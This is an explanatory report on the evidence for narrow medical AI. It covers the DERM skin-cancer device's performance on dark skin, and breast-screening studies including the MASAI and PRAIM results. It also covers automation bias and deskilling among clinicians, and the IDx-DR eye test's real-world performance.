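People most expect AI to perform unequally in dermatology, and earlier research gave them reason to. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a study of models that trace the outline of a skin lesion. The models scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. These were research models, and the performance of certified products is more relevant here.

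DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is one of the most closely examined devices. It analyzes close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions, and the NHS can use it to discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist's review. DERM has a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, allowed its use for three years while the company collects more evidence. But NICE also says in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that a health professional should review the case of anyone with black or brown skin.

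The reason is a lack of data more than a known defect. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists often use, classifies skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which only 2.2% of participants had types IV to VI, and none of those with types V or VI had skin cancer. DERM's 96% sensitivity in that trial therefore doesn't show how well it detects cancer on skin of types V and VI. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), an independent study at a hospital in north-west England, has the same limitation. It measured a sensitivity of 95.3%, but only 16 of the 1,230 lesions came from Asian patients and 4 from African patients.

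Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that there is no evidence to suggest DERM underperforms on black or brown skin. That is true, but the data include so few cancers in these patients that there would be little evidence even if DERM did underperform. The company's newer data include no missed cancers in skin types V and VI, and NICE's committee found these data encouraging but too limited. If such a sample contained ten cancers, detecting all ten would still be compatible with a true sensitivity of 69%.

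The shortage will be hard to fix because fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK are in Black and Asian people. A study would need more than 7,200 skin cancers to include 36 from these groups. NICE last reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, and NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* still rates the evidence on black and brown skin as "limited". The FDA faced the same difficulty with DermaSensor, a skin cancer device. The Hospitalist reported that the FDA required further tests after sale in groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies. Both bodies' decision not to wait for enough cases is defensible, since waiting could have kept the products from everyone for years, but it meant that the failure rate for these patients was not known before use.

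DERM also can't assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in Black and Asian patients. Patients with these lesions go straight to a dermatologist, which protects them from the software's errors but also means they gain less from it.

Clinicians are not equally accurate for everyone either. Skin Analytics told NICE that health professionals diagnose skin lesions less accurately in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, and that these patients more often end up on routine waiting lists. The company has an interest in this argument, but NICE agrees that skin cancer is harder to detect on black or brown skin and that late diagnosis has led to worse outcomes. A clinician who reviews the AI's assessment may catch a cancer it missed, but this does not bring these patients up to the standard of care that others get. An AI that is less accurate for these patients than for others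 could still be better for them than a clinician alone.

### Breast screening in Britain

Large studies of breast screening are the best evidence that narrow AI can avoid making inequalities worse. One of them, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025), simulated replacing the second human reader with Kheiron's AI on 306,839 past mammograms. If the AI disagreed with the first reader, a second human still read the mammogram.

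| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | Two human readers | With the AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Women of 60 or over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| White women | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White women | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The differences between groups existed before the AI was introduced and hardly changed with it. Cancer may be less common in some groups, so the differences do not necessarily mean that readers missed more cancers there. The results for ethnicity come from only one of the three screening centers and combine Black, Asian and other women, so a problem in one of these groups could fail to show in the total. Kheiron employees wrote much of the study. A human reader also checked each case, so the study tested the combination of reader and AI more than the AI alone.

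Kelly and colleagues compared Google's AI directly with the first human reader, on 115,973 women, and found no notable difference by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. The AI flagged Asian women somewhat too often, though mostly at thresholds that the services would not have used. For women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. The study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, and if cancer was as common among them as in the whole study, only about 20 had it.

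Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, added a step in which pairs of human readers settled the cases where the AI and the first reader disagreed. They again found no notable gaps between subgroups of the 45,602 women. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. The women also apparently came from two of the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study, so this is not really an independent result.

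Together, these studies suggest that AI is unlikely to create a large new disparity in British breast screening, at least for the larger groups. They rightly compared the AI with human readers, who are the realistic alternative for patients and also perform better for some groups than others. Even so, more than 100,000 mammograms were too few to give a clear answer for some ethnic groups.

### Can developers correct a gap?

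Developers who find a gap between groups can try to reduce it by penalizing the model for unequal error rates during training. They can also discourage the model from using signs of a patient's age, sex or race, which it can often detect in an image and may use as a shortcut. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites work by Lin and colleagues in which such training reduced the differences between groups on several sets of chest X-rays.

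A correction that makes a model fairer in one hospital may not work in another. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues showed this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), which covered skin images, photographs of the eye and X-rays, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Their corrections closed much of the gap between patient groups when the models were tested on new patients from the same source as the training data. But the models that were fairest on those patients were often no longer the fairest on data from other sources.

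In an invented example, a hospital finds that its model misses ill women more often than ill men, so it lowers the threshold for women until the two rates match. But the gap arose because most of the women had been scanned on an older machine. A second hospital, which scans everyone on the same machine, adopts the corrected model and gets more false alarms among women with no benefit.

Yang and colleagues also found that models encoding the least information about patients' demographics tended to be the fairest in new places, so a developer who cannot test everywhere could use this as a guide when choosing between models. Because this is only a tendency, a hospital would still have to check the model on its own patients, and it may have too few cases to do so. In Grampian, Kheiron needed extra cancer cases to reset a single threshold, and a hospital that wanted a separate threshold for each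 ethnic group would need a similar number from each group.

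## Do clinicians catch the errors?

Most cleared AI devices advise a clinician, who makes the final decision. If clinicians caught the software's mistakes, a model's poor performance in some hospitals or for some patients would matter much less. Harrison.ai relied partly on this idea in its petition to the FDA, where it argued that radiologists would notice a product getting worse.

How much protection a clinician adds depends on whether the clinician and the device make the same mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 20% of bleeds and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent and the radiologist confirms every bleed the detector flags, together they miss only 2%. If the radiologist looks less carefully at unflagged scans and misses 30% of the bleeds on them, together they miss 6%. If the radiologist just trusts the detector, together they miss 20%, twice as many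 as the radiologist would have missed alone.

### What a clinician needs in order to catch a mistake

To catch a mistake, a clinician needs some information that did not come from the software. Radiologists have the scan itself, and they do seem to miss different bleeds from the software when the two work separately. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 head scans, of which 176 showed a bleed. At least one of the three programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist had missed 8 of those too. (Bleeds that everyone missed don't appear in the count, because the researchers re-examined only scans that a person or program had flagged.)

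People can also correct the software. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. But the radiologists agreed with one another more when they used the tool, with an agreement score of 0.74 compared with 0.52 without it. Some of that increase probably reflects more correct answers, but it also suggests that a second radiologist who sees the same AI output is a less independent check.

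People check less when checking is laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which time pressure did not make participants follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, time pressure seemed to pull them further towards the wrong answer.

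To catch an error, the clinician also has to be able to do the task unaided and have a reason to doubt the software. With a fairly good device, there are few reasons for doubt. When 10 patients in 1,000 have a bleed and the detector catches 8 but leaves 893 scans unflagged, only 2 of the unflagged scans show a bleed, so a radiologist would have to read about 450 of them, on average, to find one missed bleed.

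### How often do readers follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

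| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is alarming, but it doesn't measure the harm the advice did, because nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The suggestions' error rate of 12 in 40 is also high, although a lower rate might have made the radiologists trust them even more.

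Software may also be wrong about the cases that people find hard anyway. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students diagnosed photographs of eardrums before and after seeing invented AI advice. Even before seeing the advice, they did worse on the three photographs for which it was wrong. Case difficulty could also explain part of the gap in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

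Comparing the same person's answers before and after the advice avoids these problems and shows smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points. The students' overall accuracy still rose by 4.4 points, but it fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease, so they missed more disease.

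The most reassuring figures come from a randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those (10%), although they may have made different errors in some of the other 108. Their accuracy rose overall.

Differences in who took part may explain some of the variation between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This suggests the smaller estimates are closer to what happens in hospitals.

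A study that scores only diagnoses may miss some of the harm from AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Bad advice from a colleague can mislead people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person.

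### Do experience, training or explanations help?

In the mammography experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience also doesn't guarantee that a clinician can see what the software missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI. Specialists who needed that much help could not have caught many of an AI's misses on such cases.

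Training physicians to use AI does not fully protect against its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which trained physicians could choose whether to consult a chatbot. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9%, and the group whose chatbot gave some wrong recommendations scored 14 points lower. The newsletter attributes the difference to AI exposure, but the control group also received AI advice, without the errors, so the trial measured the effect of the errors rather than the effect of using AI.

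Explaining the AI's output to clinicians has had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained them, though 20 dermatologists got worse while 34 improved. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not make its biased answers less misleading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

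These results weaken the case for exempting decision-support software from FDA review when doctors can check the basis of its recommendations. A doctor may not have time to check, and may find a bad explanation convincing.

A different remedy is to have the AI withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but increased false negatives.

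### When do two do better than one?

A clinician and an AI can outperform both of their separate records only if the clinician is good at judging which of them is right. For a yes-or-no question,

accuracy of the pair = share of cases where both are right + *q* × share of cases where they disagree,

where *q* is how often the clinician picks the right side in a disagreement. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases and they disagree in 26%. A doctor who settles disagreements by tossing a coin reaches 85%, which is better than working alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the doctor has to pick the right side more than 69% of the time.

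Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors fell well short of this success. The researchers gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The model was general-purpose, and someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the result doesn't mean that a clinic could do without physicians.

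Clinicians using narrow AI tools have sometimes done worse than clinicians without them. A large study of older mammography software found an AUC of 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. In the breast-screening study where second readers were good at overturning the AI, final accuracy was still only 80.8% with an AI as first reader, compared with 85.0% with a human. The AI had raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

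Colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the large bowel with a camera, has some of the better results. Software marks suspected growths on the live video, and the physician can look again immediately. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 36.7% to 44.7%. It also lowered the share of adenomas that physicians missed from 35.3% to 16.1%. The share of examinations that found an advanced growth rose less, from 11.5% to 12.7%. Most such studies compare physicians using AI only with unaided physicians, so they don't show whether physicians using AI also do better than the AI alone.

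### How many false alarms for each true one?

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention to alarms that comes from receiving too many of them, most of them false. The number of false alarms per true one is

(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value.

| Software | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bleeding detector, 7% of patients ill | 38% | 1.7 |
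| The same detector, 1% ill | 7% | 12 |
| Epic's original sepsis model in Michigan | 12% | 7 |
| Bayesian Health's sepsis software | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| Transpara's elevated rating, women with a clip | 4.9% | 19 |

In the second row, a nurse who dismissed all 107 alarms would be right 99 times. Staff therefore learn from experience to ignore the alarms, even though 8 of the 10 patients with a bleed are among those flagged. If staff skipped half the alarms at random, the detector's effective sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40% without any change in the software.

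Radiologists could dismiss many of the false alarms from the three brain-bleed programs at a glance. A false sepsis alarm usually takes longer to rule out.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, ten of which described problems such as over-reliance. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. Some clinicians lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the software was performing as well as expected. A warning that makes staff more sceptical may therefore reduce mistakes from over-reliance but increase mistakes from trusting the AI too little.

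### Does working with AI weaken clinicians' skills?

A clinician who always works with AI may get worse at the task, and so less able to correct the AI's errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for this effect in 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centers. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, in roughly the three months before and after the introduction.

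| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

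The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Physicians may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the physicians spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, and the analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. But more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

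The last row of the table fits these explanations well. The results would look the same if busier clinics or different patients had lowered detection by six percentage points for everyone and AI had then restored three. A loss of skill could also produce this pattern if AI made up for only half of it. Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop.

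Even if AI caused the fall, it is more plausible that the physicians paid less attention on days without AI than that they lost skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each did only about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations in the table, which is unlikely to have erased their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, a loss of focus and motivation. The physicians found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

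Later research has not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian physicians through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Among the six experienced physicians, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced physicians, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's share changed significantly between the first phase and the last, though the data don't exclude a modest loss.

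The Norwegian physicians had stopped using AI altogether, but the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. A temporary effect would be only partly reassuring, because most hospitals that buy AI will keep it, and their physicians will work without it mainly when it breaks down.

In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection without AI among 4,712 matched patients at one center over three years. The physicians may have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a decline. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers caution that studies of the question differ too much to support a firm conclusion. The Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses.

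In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that physicians may simply redirect their effort when a tool takes over part of a task. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it.

### When the user is part of the failure

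The way people use a device can also cause errors in its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle and pressure of the probe affect the image. The range is rough because there were only five patients, but a test on stored images would have missed this source of error.

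Recall data point the same way. Among the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 31 had reports of incorrect use, meaning broadly that someone had not used the device as its maker expected. Makers had recalled 12 of those 31 (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for other features of the devices, the estimated hazard of recall was 3.33 times as high for devices with such reports. The 95% interval, from 0.97 to 10.71, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data also do not establish that incorrect use caused the recalls. Some of the reports may have followed a recall, since the model did not account for their timing.

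Even if incorrect use did lead to some of these recalls, a maker can only recall a product, so it must have found something to correct in the device or its instructions. Ren and colleagues suggest that problems of use may arise when hospitals deploy a device in situations unlike the one it was designed for. In those cases the failure involves both the device and the user, and it may not be useful to ask which was at fault.

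It is reasonable to exclude some use errors from failures of AI safety, such as those of people who relied on a heart-rhythm monitor during a heart attack, which it was not designed to detect. But excluding all use errors would make the claim that narrow AI is safe much less useful. The claim would cover only software used as the maker intended, and buying the software doesn't ensure that a hospital's staff will use it that way. Advocates who exclude a radiologist's mistakes also can't credit the detector with the bleeds that the radiologist catches, so a buyer has to judge it by the 20% of bleeds it misses, not the 2% that both it and the radiologist miss.

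If makers can't assume that clinicians will catch the software's errors, their task is harder. The failure rate then depends on both the clinician and the software, and a maker can learn it only by testing them together, under realistic workloads and with the usual proportion of ill patients. The software's narrowness helps less here, because even if a detector can only produce a score, a tired radiologist can respond to that score in many ways. A hospital that halves the time for each scan may change the failure rate even though the software stays the same.

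## Where has narrow medical AI been shown to work?

The strongest evidence that a narrow medical AI can help patients comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so software that could safely do some of the second readings would be valuable. Swedish researchers tested such software in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

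### What the AI decided in MASAI

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that recruited women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Any woman eligible for screening could take part, and only 172 opted out. After the images were taken, a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, the ScreenPoint Medical program later studied at Johns Hopkins. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results between the two groups must come from the AI or from chance.

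Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their own reading. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

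The AI therefore never cleared a woman on its own. Its score determined whether her mammogram got a second reader. Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, so most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of called-back women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
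| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists without it (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial was large and randomised, so this is strong evidence that AI can improve a service while saving labour, which few medical technologies do.

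The radiologists deserve some of the credit. They called back only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, so they overruled the AI more often than they followed it. If they had called back the whole group, false alarms would have been far more common.

Finding more cancers also doesn't always help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, from 67 to 100.

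### Why the missed cancers matter most

A count of detected cancers cannot show how many a programme misses. A woman whose mammogram looks clear does not have a biopsy, so if she has cancer, nobody knows until she develops symptoms or comes for her next screening. Cancers found between screenings are called interval cancers, and according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* they are typically more aggressive. They were the main outcome of MASAI, and the most important one for safety, because using AI meant that most women's mammograms were read by one person instead of two. If the AI gave a visible cancer a low score, only that person could notice it.

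The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI as no worse than standard reading if the data ruled out a 20% increase. The upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, narrowly met that criterion.

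This is good evidence that screening with far fewer readings did not miss many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that it missed fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), though chance could explain either difference.

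A clear reduction in interval cancers would have been hard to show. ecancer cites estimates that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. If a quarter of the 93 in the standard group were visible, that is about 23, and an AI that helped radiologists catch half of them would leave about 81. The trial found 82 in the AI group, which is roughly what a useful AI would produce. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to confirm a difference that small.

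Part of the difference in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, comes from the way researchers calculate it. They divide the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. The AI group's total is 65 higher, probably because the AI helped find some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. These extra cancers raise the sensitivity even if finding them prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

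MASAI took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine, one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity. A recent review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reports that only one randomised trial has shown increased cancer detection. It estimates an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI working alone, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new programme, and recommends that each programme test the software locally. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

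### Routine use in Germany

PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme, covered a wider range of settings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists used mammography machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either or both could use AI software from the German company Vara.

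Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and acted as a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of those suspicious mammograms to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

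After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). The call-back rate was about the same.

The adjustment was necessary because the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, difficult cases ended up more often in the group without AI, and the effect is visible in the raw counts.

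| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share tagged as normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers per 1,000 tagged mammograms | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers per 1,000 other mammograms | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000 mammograms overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The overall rates differ by only 7% because the AI group had more of the easy mammograms. Among mammograms without a tag, which included nearly all the cancers, the AI group's rate was 25% higher. Eisemann and colleagues also accounted for which radiologists had read each mammogram, and gave most weight to those who often worked both with and without AI.

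This approach can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded. The true benefit could be larger than 17.6% if radiologists moved the most worrying of the untagged mammograms to their usual viewer, or smaller if they tended to use the AI on women who were at higher risk for reasons that weren't recorded. To check for remaining bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention that should have no effect. The result was 0.8%, close to zero, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, had also changed their analysis plan when they learned how radiologists were choosing when to use the AI.

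The benefit of finding the additional cancers was less clear in PRAIM than in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that chance could explain. Results on interval cancers will take two to three years of follow-up. Still, PRAIM shows that the gain in detection in MASAI was probably not limited to one product or one make of machine.

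### An eye test without a doctor

In both screening studies, a radiologist made the final decision. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic retinopathy in people with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, and no clinician needs to interpret the images. In 2018 it became the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis in this way.

Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph each eye twice. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs and prompts staff to retake them if necessary. Another checks for damage such as small haemorrhages and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.

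*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The company had finalized the software before the trial and discussed the targets with the FDA. Clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an independent reading center in Wisconsin graded those images to provide the standard for judging the system's results.

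Of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, the system detected 173, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower in this test because it took place in real clinics and used a stricter standard. The system gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading center could grade.

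The share of patients who got a result was much lower at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 320 of 875 patients (37%) got no result, either because staff could not take the photographs or because the system could not analyse them. These patients were older on average and had smaller pupils, and cataracts were a frequent obstacle. Eyes with severe retinopathy were also harder to photograph, so the test often failed for people who needed it.

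Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the rules for taking photographs. In the American trial, staff could try again and could widen the patient's pupils with eye drops, which 23.6% of patients needed. The German researchers allowed neither, to imitate a busy clinic without an eye specialist. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, close to the 63.4% who got a result in Karlsburg, where staff had only one attempt. Practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unreadable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

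When the German system gave a result, it recognised severe retinopathy well, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Compared with an eye specialist's examination, it overstated the severity in 41.0% of patients and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overstatement as the safer error, which is fair for a screening test, although it uses specialists' appointments for people who may not need them. The specialists may have missed some of the disease the AI reported, but this is unlikely to explain all the overstatements, because specialists who graded the same photographs also saw less disease than the AI did.

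The choice of standard can affect measured accuracy as much for eye disease as for sepsis. In a Dutch test described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic*, a version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another.

Even a correct result helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial of an autonomous eye test in young people with diabetes. Of the 25 whose test was positive, 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months and nine did not. In the comparison group, which had no AI test, 18 people (22%) saw a specialist, and none of them had the disease. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first group had just learned that they might be ill.

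### What happens without the device

Clinicians also miss many cases, so the misses of these systems are a weaker argument against them. In MASAI, two radiologists without AI found 73.8% of the cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives similar figures for the German programme from 2011 to 2016, at 69.9% to 71.7%. For eye disease, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison with the AI system's 87% is rough, but the difference is large.

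Many people with diabetes do not have a yearly eye examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a finding that only 50% to 60% of those on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, had one. The rate was 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and among low-income patients in cities.

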